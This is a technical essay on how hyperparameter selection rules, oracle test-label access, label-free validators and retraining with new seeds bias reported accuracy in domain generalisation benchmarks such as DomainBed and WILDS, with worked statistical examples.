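These correlations are much higher than those within and between runs in *Ensemble of Averages*, probably because the pool included some very poor configurations. A higher correlation also doesn't reliably mean lower regret. The plain leave-one-domain-out mean has a higher correlation on both datasets than the mean minus the standard deviation, but its regret is almost twice as large.

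A simple calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose a score sorts a pool into m equal tiers without error but orders the configurations within each tier at random. Its expected rank correlation with test accuracy is then about

$$1-\frac{1}{m^2}.$$

With two tiers, the correlation is 0.75. With four tiers of 16 configurations each, it is 0.94, the same as for training-domain validation on Office-Home. Yet such a score would be useless for choosing among the best 16 of the 64 configurations, so its top-ranked configuration would be a random member of the top tier. A correlation calculated over the whole pool mostly reflects the easy task of identifying bad learning rates.

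Even without tiers, the correlation is weaker near the top. If the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.87 over the whole pool, it falls to about 0.62 within the top 15% by selection score, which is the top 3 of 20 runs. If the overall correlation is 0.5, it falls to 0.25.

Zaveri's later comparison of ten rules agrees with this. One rule used leave-one-domain-out scores only to choose between the two configurations with the best validation scores on the training domains. It changed the choice in 11 of 22 domains, and the new choice was better in five and worse in six. Rules that chose among the top four or top eight also did slightly worse on average than keeping the top-ranked configuration, though all the intervals included zero.

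The regret figures probably overstate how much a better rule could gain. Zaveri measured each configuration's test accuracy with two seeds, and the best of 64 such measurements is high partly by luck. Retraining that configuration would give a somewhat lower score and so a smaller regret.

If training-domain validation reliably finds the top tier of runs, the mean test accuracy of the three it ranks highest is a reasonable estimate of what a sensibly tuned run achieves. Its weak ordering within the tier does not matter for this estimate, because any three members would do. But small gaps between these averages are an unreliable basis for ranking methods, since the three runs from each method are close to a random draw from its better ones. With a standard deviation of 2 points within the tier, the gap between two such averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, larger than nearly all the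 leads over ERM in DomainBed.

### Selection rules in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly keep DomainBed's rules but vary the search budget and what they average. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* runs the full search, *Moment Alignment* runs a smaller one but reports results under two rules, and Napoli and Borin average over seeds before ranking configurations. The 2026 paper on adaptive temperature control validates on a held-out training domain.

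Zaveri compared ten rules and kept plain training-domain validation, because none of the alternatives met the criteria for another round of testing. It also requires the least computation. For the 14 new test domains, it needed 2,688 model fits, and computing the leave-one-domain-out scores for the frozen rule's shortlists took another 4,896 fits.

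## What does validation on shifted data add, and what does it cost?

Validating on shifted data can identify good runs that validation on the training domain misses. How much this helps, and what bias it leaves, depends on where the shifted data come from and whether they have labels.

| Validation data | What it assumes about deployment | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples from the test domain (oracle selection) | The user can label some data from the place where they will use the model | The result holds only for users with such labels, and it is too high if the same examples choose the run and test it |
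| Labelled examples from a different shifted domain | A run that copes with one new domain will cope with the next | The validation score is too high. The test score is fair, but the chosen run may suit only the validation domain |
| Unlabelled examples from the test domain | Something measurable without labels, such as the model's confidence, rises and falls with accuracy | Confidently wrong models can rank first |

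### A separate hospital for validation

Most WILDS datasets include labelled validation data from domains that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. In Camelyon17, these data are 34,904 tissue squares from a fourth hospital. iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs, uses 243 automatic cameras for training, another 32 for validation and another 48 for testing. Koh and colleagues used these validation sets to choose the hyperparameters and the checkpoint within each run.

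*OoD-Bench* (2021) uses the same approach and explicitly assumes that models that generalise well to the validation domain also generalise well to the test domain. It uses this rather than leave-one-domain-out validation, which multiplies the number of training runs and, when there are only two training domains, trains each model on a single domain.

Koh and colleagues compared the two ways of tuning ERM on six datasets. The table gives test scores in the new domains, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

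| Dataset | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 29.8 ± 0.6 | 31.0 ± 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 65.8 ± 4.9 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |
| FMoW, satellite images (accuracy in the worst region) | 31.9 ± 0.8 | 32.8 ± 0.5 |
| PovertyMap, satellite images (correlation with wealth) | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.07 |
| Amazon, product reviews (accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.8 ± 0.8 |
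| Py150, code completion (accuracy) | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 67.9 ± 0.1 |

Three datasets show a gain and none shows a loss, but the evidence for each gain is weak. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 4.5-point gain on Camelyon17 has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the other two gains are also smaller than two standard errors. Tuning on the fourth hospital also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%, so it was a poor choice for anyone who wanted to use the model there.

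In DomainBed, by contrast, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation. Koh and colleagues suggest this could be because DomainBed's datasets have fewer domains, and those domains can differ greatly, as cartoons do from photographs.

A simple model shows why the number of domains matters. Suppose a run's accuracy in a domain is the sum of a general part, with standard deviation σ_g across runs, and a part specific to that domain, with standard deviation σ_d. If a researcher ranks runs by their average over m validation domains and tests them on t others, the correlation between the two averages is

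$$r=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_d^2/m\right)\left(\sigma_g^2+\sigma_d^2/t\right)}}.$$

When the two standard deviations are equal, one validation hospital and one test hospital give a correlation of 0.5, while 32 validation cameras and 48 test cameras give 0.97. Only adding hospitals would raise the hospital correlation, not labelling more tissue from the fourth hospital, because the formula already excludes measurement error within each domain.

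### What the fourth hospital says about the fifth

On Camelyon17, the validation hospital gave no warning of the largest difference between methods at the test hospital.

| Method | Fourth hospital (validation) | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 59.5 ± 7.7 |
| IRM | 86.2 ± 1.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 ± 2.2 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
| ERM | 84.9 ± 3.1 | 70.3 ± 6.4 |

The order reverses between the fourth and fifth hospitals. The differences at the fourth are small enough to be noise, and CORAL and IRM had an advantage there because Koh and colleagues tuned their penalty weights on that hospital's data. But ERM's 10.8-point lead over CORAL at the fifth hospital is more than three standard errors. Li and colleagues found the same problem with noisy digits, where the best models at one noise level often failed at the next.

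Later studies confirm that Camelyon17 is a hard case. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. The variation remained large after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds don't fully explain it. Strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

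*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) gives a reason to validate on data from outside the training hospitals. It retrained the last layer of several networks many times, using a method that encourages the classifiers to differ. Some did better than ordinary classifiers at the fifth hospital but worse at the training hospitals, so training-domain validation would have rejected them. The paper also plots this comparison for the fourth hospital, and it found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets.

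However, a run that stands out at one new hospital may not stand out at another. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also trained sets of deliberately different models on Camelyon17. The models that did best at the fourth hospital were typically not the ones that did best at the fifth, although the relative gains in accuracy were similar. The paper concludes that selecting a model without labels from the target hospital remains a problem on this dataset.

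Developers who repeatedly used the fifth hospital's data would eventually tune their methods to it as well. Koh and colleagues therefore ask them to use the validation sets throughout development and the test sets only for final evaluation. This precaution matters most for Camelyon17, which has a single test hospital.

### Why DomainBed limits access to test labels

Oracle selection avoids the gap between validation and test domains, but it needs a limit on how often researchers may consult the test labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. They allow 20 queries per algorithm, one for each configuration in the search.

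This is why they forbid early stopping and use only each run's last checkpoint for oracle selection. Choosing the best checkpoint by test-domain accuracy would take one query per checkpoint, so 20 runs with 50 checkpoints each would need 1,000 queries instead of 20. It could also change the results greatly. Kalischek and colleagues found that their ERM score rose by ten points when they picked checkpoints on the test data.

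Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that the resulting scores can be too optimistic, because they use the test domain, or too pessimistic, because 20 queries allow only a small search. As an alternative, they mention a technique from differential privacy that adds random noise to each accuracy before showing it to the researcher. The noise makes it harder to fit the validation set through repeated queries.

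They do consider oracle selection useful for developing a method that has no selection rule yet. If an oracle finds no good run in the sweep, a better rule won't find one either. But they ask researchers to label such results clearly and not to compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

### Would anyone deploy a model without testing it?

*Moment Alignment* defends oracle selection by arguing that practitioners rarely deploy a model untested. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead treats oracle selection as a leak of test information, on the grounds that domain generalisation means doing well on unseen domains.

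Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) make a practical objection in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that anyone with labelled data from the target domain should use them for training, because some labels are better than none.

Including one slide from the fifth hospital in the training data raised ERM's average accuracy from 71.0% to 82.9%. Without that slide, the standard deviation between seeds was 6.3 points, so if scores were normally distributed, the best of 20 runs would be expected to reach 82.8%. A single run trained with the slide was therefore about as accurate, on average, as the run an oracle would pick from 20 trained without it.

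But training on every label leaves none for testing. The runs with the extra slide had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so some probably still performed poorly. A hospital with several labelled slides would do well to train on some and keep the rest for a final check.

That final check is also a weaker use of labels than oracle selection, because the user decides only whether one finished model is good enough, while oracle selection ranks a whole sweep. Careful users do test before deployment, which justifies reporting how a chosen model does on new data, but it justifies ranking 20 runs on test labels only if users would have enough labels to do the same.

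### Search spaces chosen with test results in view

Yu and colleagues note that test information may also leak when researchers use test results to narrow hyperparameter ranges. Suppose configurations' scores on the test domain have a standard deviation of 3 points. If a researcher drops the worse half before the official sweep, the average score rises by 2.4 points.

Narrowing a hyperparameter's search range is harmless if the reason comes from the training data. For example, Yu and colleagues changed the range for MMD because the training loss did not fall in the old one.

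Their main remedy is to test each trained model on several domains, so that one configuration has to suit them all. To measure the effect, they trained on three domains of a dataset and tested on the other three. They define leakage as the oracle's test accuracy minus the accuracy with training-domain validation. The table gives leakage in percentage points for an oracle that had to choose one configuration for one, two or three test domains. NICO++ contains photographs of objects against different backgrounds.

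| Test domains | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Leakage defined this way can't grow when oracle selection must use one configuration for more domains, because a shared configuration can't beat the best one for each domain. The size of the reduction is therefore more informative than its direction. If a configuration's scores in different domains were independent and equally variable, and training-domain validation were no better than a random choice, leakage would fall by 29% with two domains and 42% with three. Three of the four groups come close to these figures.

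Some of this "leakage" is real improvement, because an oracle finds configurations that actually work better in the test domain, and a user with labels could find them too. The figures are better read as the total advantage of having test labels than as the bias in an oracle score.

Yu and colleagues then re-evaluated ten methods on DomainNet and NICO++, with two test domains per model. They also replaced the usual starting weights, which come from training on ImageNet's labelled photographs and may already contain much of what the test domains require. On Office-Home, for example, retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for retraining the whole network.

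Under the new protocol, with the same ResNet-50 architecture, RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr fell from third to eighth. SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training, stayed first. The starting weights and the number of test domains changed together, so these results don't show how much the extra test domains mattered.

### How many labels does a ranking need?

A hundred labeled examples are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but ranking the runs of a sweep takes far more. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 100 independent examples is 4 points, so a model that has fallen to 60% will be obvious.

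With 1,000 examples, the standard error of one accuracy is 1.26 points. If a researcher scores two runs on separate sets of 1,000, the difference between them has a standard error of 1.26 × √2, or about 1.8 points. A run whose true accuracy is one point higher than the other's then comes out ahead only 71% of the time.

Scoring both runs on the same examples removes the noise from images that are easy or hard for both. If only run A is right on a share b of the examples and only run B on a share c, the gap is b − c, and its standard error on N examples is

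$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

The table applies this to two runs near 80% whose true accuracies differ by one point.

| Examples that only one run gets right | Standard error with 1,000 examples | Chance that the better run scores higher | Examples needed for the gap to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (independent mistakes) | 1.8 points | 71% | 12,800 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 84% | 4,000 |
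| 4% | 0.6 | 94% | 1,600 |

If the runs' mistakes are independent, pairing doesn't help. At 10%, pairing helps as much as having about three times as many labels. Even with the sample sizes in the last column, the difference would be significant only about half the time.

A small labelled set can still be useful for selection. Suppose 20 runs have normally distributed true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each pair of runs differs on 10% of examples. The top run in a perfect ranking would be, on average, 3.7 points above the mean.

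| Labelled examples | Correlation with true accuracy | Real gain from choosing the top run | Amount by which its validation score is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

These calculations treat every example as independent. If 1,000 tissue squares come equally from ten slides, and the differences between two runs have a correlation of 0.1 within a slide, the squares provide only as much information as about 92 independent ones (1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1)). A fixed number of labelled squares is therefore much more informative when spread across many slides.

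### Selection without labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation assumes that users have plenty of data from the target domain but no labels for it. Its methods train on this data together with labelled data from a source domain. To choose a run, researchers need a validator, a selection score that requires no target labels.

One validator, information maximisation, rewards a model for being confident about each example while spreading its predictions over all the classes. If pᵢ is the list of class probabilities that the model gives for example i, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the score is

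$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\right)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(p_i).$$

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a model assigns 90% probability to one class for half the images and to the other class for the rest. Its score is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37. A model that gives exactly the opposite answers has the same score, even though one may classify 90% of the images correctly and the other only 10%.

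Musgrave and colleagues tested this validator and two others in their 2021 study. On Office31, a dataset of office objects with six pairs of source and target domains, the best method averaged 88.7% with oracle-selected settings, and DANN, an older baseline, averaged 86.7%. When information maximisation was used to select the method, settings and checkpoint, accuracy averaged 11.9 points below the oracle's. With a validator called DEV, it averaged 14.8 points below, and both losses were several times larger than the two-point gap between the methods.

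Those figures already exclude models that did badly on the source domain. Without that filter, DEV chose a model with 3.2% accuracy on every Office31 task, which is chance level for 31 classes. Validators did better when the method was fixed in advance. DEV then lost only 3.3 points with the MCC method but 11.0 with RTN, and the RTN loss varied widely between tasks.

Published results often don't show this loss. Musgrave and colleagues examined 35 papers with official code and found that the code for 30 of them used all the target labels for selection. Six of the papers said they used a label-free validator or a related method, but the code for five of those six used the target labels.

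### A top-5 average for comparing validators

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tested validators on a million checkpoints from ten methods. They score a validator mainly by the rank correlation between its scores and target accuracy. They weight each checkpoint by the square of its relative rank by validator score or by accuracy, whichever is higher, so a checkpoint at the top of either ranking counts four times as much as one halfway up both.

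The weighting penalises a validator that orders most models correctly but ranks bad ones first. In one artificial example, two validators both have an ordinary rank correlation of 0.92, but their weighted correlations are 0.67 and 0.94.

They use a top-k average for a different purpose, to compare pairs of a method and a validator. Correlation between validator score and target accuracy would not work here, because a validator can perfectly rank the runs of a method that always does badly. They take the checkpoint with the highest validator score from each run, rank the runs by that score, and average the target accuracy of the top five.

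Musgrave and colleagues decided against using this average to judge validators in general, because it ignores every run outside the top k and any choice of k is arbitrary. It was also less stable than the weighted correlation. Adding random noise to the accuracies changed its ranking of validators much more, even with k = 100.

The next table gives the top-5 averages over three datasets, using the validator with the highest weighted correlation for each method. The oracle column adds back the reported accuracy loss from using the validator. "Source accuracy" is accuracy on held-out source data, the equivalent of training-domain validation. ClassAMI measures how well a model's predictions match natural clusters in its features, and BNM gives higher scores to confident and varied predictions.

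| Method | Validator | Top 5 by validator | Top 5 by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | ClassAMI | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| BNM | ClassAMI | 66.5 | 69.2 |
| IM | ClassAMI | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| ATDOC | BNM | 64.5 | 66.2 |
| DANN | Source accuracy | 62.2 | 67.6 |
| CDAN | Source accuracy | 62.1 | 67.4 |
| GVB | Source accuracy | 61.7 | 68.0 |
| MMD | Source accuracy | 61.5 | 66.5 |
| MCD | Source accuracy | 60.7 | 64.9 |
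| BSP | Source accuracy | 59.8 | 63.1 |

When each method's best validator replaces the oracle, GVB falls from fourth to seventh and ATDOC rises from eighth to fourth. The methods lose 1.7 to 6.3 points, and would probably lose more on a new task, because finding the best of 35 validator variants for each method required target labels.

Source accuracy failed as a selection criterion on DomainNet126, a smaller version of DomainNet. It ranked most checkpoints correctly but often ranked the unadapted model first. DANN's top five runs averaged 57.2% when selected by an oracle, about 7 points above the unadapted model, but 50.3% when selected by source accuracy, the same as with no adaptation.

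### Predicting accuracy in a new domain

Results from larger collections of models are similarly mixed. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. One of the better predictors, ATC, learns a confidence threshold from labelled validation data and uses the share of test examples above it as the predicted accuracy. Another, Agreement, uses how often different models give the same answer.

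The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and true performance. The last column gives the highest value among all ten predictors.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially corrupted images) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Office-Home | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
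| TerraIncognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, worst subgroup) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 |

The predictors work well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most, but are much less reliable on natural shifts. At Camelyon17's fifth hospital, choosing models by Agreement would be worse than choosing at random. A different predictor reaches 0.80 there, but a user would need labels to know which predictor to choose.

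The benchmark ranks models with different architectures, but the runs in a sweep usually share one. Earlier studies that compared only models with the same architecture mostly reported correlations above 0.95, so these predictors may work better within a sweep, at least on corrupted images, which those studies used most.

Labelling a few target examples may still be more useful. If the accuracies of the models in a mixed pool have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each pair of models differs on 20% of examples, accuracy measured with 100 independent labels would have a correlation of about 0.95 with true accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues likewise warn that an inconsistent validator can waste time and money that would be better spent on labelling the target data.

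## Does retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds remove the bias?

Retraining a configuration with new seeds removes the bias from a lucky original seed, but not the bias from using the test domain to choose the configuration. Suppose a method's runs average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points between configurations and 2 points between seeds. If scores are normally distributed and a researcher tries 20 configurations once each, the best run should score about 76.7%. New runs of the same configuration should average about 74.7%, because the 2-point drop removes the original seed's luck.

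### Search, discard, retrain

The two-stage protocol separates the runs that choose a configuration from the runs that measure it.

1. Train the sweep and choose a configuration with a rule fixed in advance.
2. Discard all scores from the sweep, including those of the chosen configuration.
3. Train the chosen configuration several times with seeds that the sweep did not use.
4. Report the mean and standard deviation of the new test scores, whatever they turn out to be.

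In the earlier notation, the winning run scored m + c + e. The average of r new runs keeps the configuration effect c but replaces the seed effect e:

$$m + c + \frac{e'_1 + e'_2 + \dots + e'_r}{r}.$$

The new seed effects played no part in the choice, so they average zero.

The second step is easy to skip. If the researcher counts the winning run as one of five reported seeds, a fifth of that run's luck stays in the average, which is 0.4 points in the sweep above.

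The new seeds must also be ones that were not used to choose the configuration. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes an experiment with SMAC, a program that tunes the settings of other algorithms. When SMAC evaluated every configuration on one fixed seed, it quickly found settings that did very well on that seed but not on 1,000 others. Using 10 or 100 seeds per configuration was slower but produced settings that did better on the other seeds. The best results came from SMAC's standard procedure, which runs the most promising configurations on more seeds.

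### Scores before and after retraining

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of reinforcement learning algorithms. Each search screened about 230 candidate programs in short training runs, then fully trained the last five with three seeds each and kept the best. For nine tasks, they retrained the winning program and compared its new score with the score that got it selected. The new score was lower on seven tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale normalised for each task, and higher on the other two. They report the new scores throughout.

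Selection bias predicts drops like these, but seven or more drops out of nine would happen 9% of the time even if rises and drops were equally likely. The new runs may also not have been fully independent of the old ones, because the protocol specifies the same three seeds (0, 42 and 123) for every full evaluation. They may therefore have started from the same initial weights and benefited from some of the same luck.

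One of their tasks, MountainCar, shows that an average over three seeds can be unreliable. In each run, the agent either learns to drive a car up a hill and scores about −130, or fails and scores −200. Two of three early runs failed, giving an average of −178.6, but when the same program was run ten times, only two runs failed and the average was −144.9. Li, Ge and colleagues also used ten seeds for the baseline, which keeps the comparison fair. But a researcher who adds seeds only after a disappointing result is selecting again, so it is safer to fix the number beforehand.

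Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, reports a larger reversal in a search for reward signals that help a reinforcement learning program learn. The study compared random search with CMA-ES, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Each method tried 120 candidates on two tasks with three seeds per task. Metoyer then retrained the top three from each method with ten new seeds per task, kept the best one from each method, and retrained those two with 20 more. The table gives the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over training.

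| Search method | Top 3, search score | Same 3, ten new seeds | Winner, ten new seeds | Winner, 20 more seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Random search | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

CMA-ES led by 0.12 on the top-3 average before retraining and trailed by 0.07 afterwards. Anyone relying on the scores from before retraining would have recommended the wrong search method for these two tasks, or at least one with no visible advantage.

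If the selected candidates had lucky seeds, that can explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why all three random-search candidates improved. Metoyer suggests that the particular sets of seeds may have mattered, because candidates evaluated together shared their seeds and the two methods used different seeds for retraining. An unlucky set would lower the scores of every candidate that shared it.

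The last column is needed because the ten-seed scores were also used to pick the winner. If the three random-search candidates were equally good, picking the highest-scoring one would inflate its score by about 0.02. The observed drop was 0.05, and ordinary seed variation could account for the rest.

*Continual learning* means training on a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), the selected configuration scored 23.4 during the search and 18.5 in the final evaluation, which used a different task order. The configuration that eventually led scored 22.4 in the search and 23.2 in the final evaluation. The tasks were interchangeable by design, so the paper attributes the drop to seed noise rather than to tuning for one order.

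None of these drops involved choosing a model under distribution shift, where seeds can matter much more. For the fifth hospital, we earlier used spreads of 7 points between seeds and 3 between configurations. With those spreads, the best of 20 runs should score 84.2%, but its configuration should average only 72.2% when retrained with new seeds.

### A configuration chosen on the test domain

If the researcher ranked the runs by test accuracy, retraining doesn't remove the advantage of oracle selection. The retrained average of 74.7% correctly describes that configuration's accuracy at that hospital, but not the accuracy someone would get from the method if they had to choose a configuration without labels.

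The average over new seeds may not reflect the configuration's performance at another hospital. Suppose half the variance between configurations is shared across hospitals and half is specific to the test hospital. Retraining with new seeds doesn't remove the hospital-specific half, so the chosen configuration would average 74.7% at the hospital used to select it and 72.3% at a new one. Running more seeds at the first hospital would not reveal this difference.

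A finite test set creates a smaller version of the same problem. Some configurations happen to suit its particular images and will still suit them after retraining. If this effect has a standard deviation of 1 point across configurations, the chosen configuration should average 75.0% on the original test images after retraining and 74.5% on new images from the same hospital.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures this kind of inflation in simulations of language model benchmarks. Choosing the best variant of a system and reporting its score on the same test questions overstated its performance by 1.5 points with 3 variants and by 4.0 points with 50. When two equally good systems tried different numbers of variants, the one with more variants scored higher in 71% to 88% of comparisons.

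The remedy is to measure the retrained models on data that was not used to choose the configuration. New images from the same hospital remove the bias that comes from a configuration happening to suit the original test images, provided they come from different slides, but removing the bias specific to that hospital requires images from another one.

### Repeating the whole search

Retraining with new seeds measures only the chosen configuration, so evaluating a method together with its tuning procedure requires repeating the search. In the sweep of 20 runs, the average over five new seeds has a standard error of 0.9 points. But the true average of the chosen configuration also varies between searches, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Across complete repetitions, the retrained average therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, two and a half times the standard error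 from the five seeds.

For the same reason, a researcher with 105 runs can estimate a method's performance more precisely by doing five complete searches and retraining each chosen configuration once with a new seed than by doing one search and retraining its chosen configuration with 85 new seeds. The standard error is 1.3 points with five searches and 2.1 points with one.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested models under distribution shift on 15 tasks with tabular data, such as health surveys and loan records. For the main results, they ran one search of 100 trials per model and task and chose the configuration by accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. As a check, they ran the whole search three times with different seeds for five models on three tasks.

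In one of these tasks, the models predict whether a college has a low completion rate, and they are tested on types of college missing from the training data. The table gives test accuracy in percent. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM combine many decision trees, and the other two models are neural networks.

| Model | First search | Second search | Third search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 88.5 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
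| FT-Transformer | 85.9 | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| MLP | 84.5 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| XGBoost | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| LightGBM | 82.2 | 83.9 | 83.7 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that the variation is minimal, because the 95% intervals of repeated searches nearly always overlap. This fits CatBoost, which came first every time, but FT-Transformer fell from second place to last, so one search was not enough to rank the models below CatBoost.

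Their intervals reflect only sampling error from the test set, which here has 1,352 colleges. That error almost disappears on a task about high blood pressure, which has more than 500,000 test records. There, FT-Transformer led MLP by 2.1 points after the first search and trailed by 0.3 after each of the other two. Training and tuning must have caused nearly all of that change.

A search whose results vary between runs can still support a claim about a large effect. *OpenJarvis* (2026) uses a language model to search for better configurations of a personal AI system. Across three complete searches, final accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points, while searching raised accuracy by 13 to 32 points over not searching.

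For their main results, Wiles and colleagues choose a configuration separately for each of five seeds. With a fixed grid of configurations, this amounts to repeating the search five times. The standard deviation they report therefore includes variation from choosing different configurations. In the experiments where some groups have little data, it also includes variation from drawing different samples from those groups.

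Validation data from other domains gave slightly higher top scores on Camelyon17, which tests on new hospitals, while validation data from the training domains did so on iWildCam, which tests on new camera locations. The methods compared similarly with either choice.

Their repetition doesn't equalise the tuning budgets. Plain networks had three configurations, one for each learning rate. IRM, CORAL and DANN also had four possible penalty weights, though no method could have more than eight models per seed. In a sweep like the one above, with a validation score that correlates at 0.5 with test accuracy, choosing among eight configurations instead of three would add about 1 point. Wiles and colleagues say that much larger sweeps might improve each method's results but would take too much compute.

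### One sweep under every protocol

The table compares the protocols on the same method, which has a mean accuracy of 70 and standard deviations of 3 between configurations and 2 between seeds. The sweep tries 20 configurations once each. Selection uses test accuracy in every row except the last, which uses a validation score with a correlation of 0.5. Retraining uses five new seeds per configuration.

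| Protocol | Expected score | What it estimates | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all runs | 70.0 | A run with settings drawn at random from the search range | 20 |
| Best run | 76.7 | The best network that someone with test labels can pick from 20 | 20 |
| Top-3 average | 75.3 | The average of the three best networks in such a sweep | 20 |
| Best configuration, retrained | 74.7 | A new run with the settings of the best network | 25 |
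| Top 3 configurations, retrained | 73.7 | A new run with settings picked at random from the top three | 35 |
| One run chosen by validation | 73.4 | The network that someone without test labels gets from 20 runs | 20 |

The top-3 average is 0.6 points above the retrained score of the best configuration, 1.6 points above that of its own three configurations, and 1.9 points above the result for a user who has only the validation score. These gaps would widen if scores varied more between seeds.

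The last row is already a fair score for the chosen network. Retraining its configuration with new seeds would give between 70.0% and 73.4%, depending on how much of its high validation score came from good settings rather than a lucky seed.

Retraining five times adds only 5 runs to the 20 in this sweep. Repeating the search five times, with one new run after each, takes 105 runs and has the same expected score of 74.7%. The extra 80 runs measure uncertainty better but do not make the average less biased.

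A researcher could instead use several seeds for each configuration during the search. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between exploring more settings and measuring each one well. With 20 search runs, the chosen configuration averages 74.7% after retraining if the search tries 20 configurations once each, 74.2% if it tries 10 twice, and 73.0% if it tries 4 five times, so exploring more settings works better here. If the standard deviation between seeds is 7 points, the three plans give 72.2%, 72.4% and 72.1%, so the choice hardly matters.

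In its own experiments, the same paper trains the configuration at the 95th percentile of the search, rather than the best one, with five seeds. In a large sweep of the method above, the run at that percentile would score about 75.9%, and its configuration would average 74.1% on retraining. Because these figures depend on a fixed quantile, they don't rise systematically with the size of the sweep, so they are easier to compare between methods with different budgets.

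The number of new seeds should depend on how much results vary between seeds. With five new seeds per configuration and the seed variation that Zaveri found on camera-trap photographs, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 2-point lead would still be weak evidence. At the fifth hospital, where the standard deviation across seeds is 7 points, reducing that standard error to 1 point would take 98 seeds per configuration.

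### Splitting seeds after the fact

If a benchmark has released the score of every run, and each configuration has at least two seeds, a reader can remove the bias from lucky seeds without training anything. The reader chooses a configuration using some of the seeds and reports its scores on the others. Repeating this with the two groups swapped and averaging the results uses all the data.

The invented sweep from the first section has three seeds for each of four configurations. Here we use one seed to choose the configuration and the other two to measure it.

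| Choosing seed | Configuration chosen | Score on that seed | Mean on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 76 | 76.0 |
| 2 | B | 83 | 63.5 |
| 3 | C | 79 | 74.5 |
| Average | | 79.3 | 71.3 |

The 8-point drop estimates how much luck inflates the best score when we choose from one run per configuration. If we choose using two seeds and measure on the third, we pick configuration C every time, and its average score on the third seed is 76.0%. Choosing with more seeds finds a better configuration here, but twelve runs are too few to say how often that would happen.

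Splitting the seeds slightly understates the result that could be achieved by choosing with all of them, because only some are used to choose. In the sweep with standard deviations of 3 and 2, with 20 configurations and four seeds each, choosing with two seeds gives an average of 75.1%, while choosing with all four would give 75.3%. No seed number should appear in both halves, even for different configurations. If seed 1 stands for the same data split or the same starting weights throughout, using it to choose one configuration and to measure another would let the same luck affect both the choice and the measurement.

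Averaging over all possible splits, or using one fixed beforehand, avoids the bias that picking a favourable split would bring back. The results from different splits share most of their runs, so their spread is not a valid standard error.

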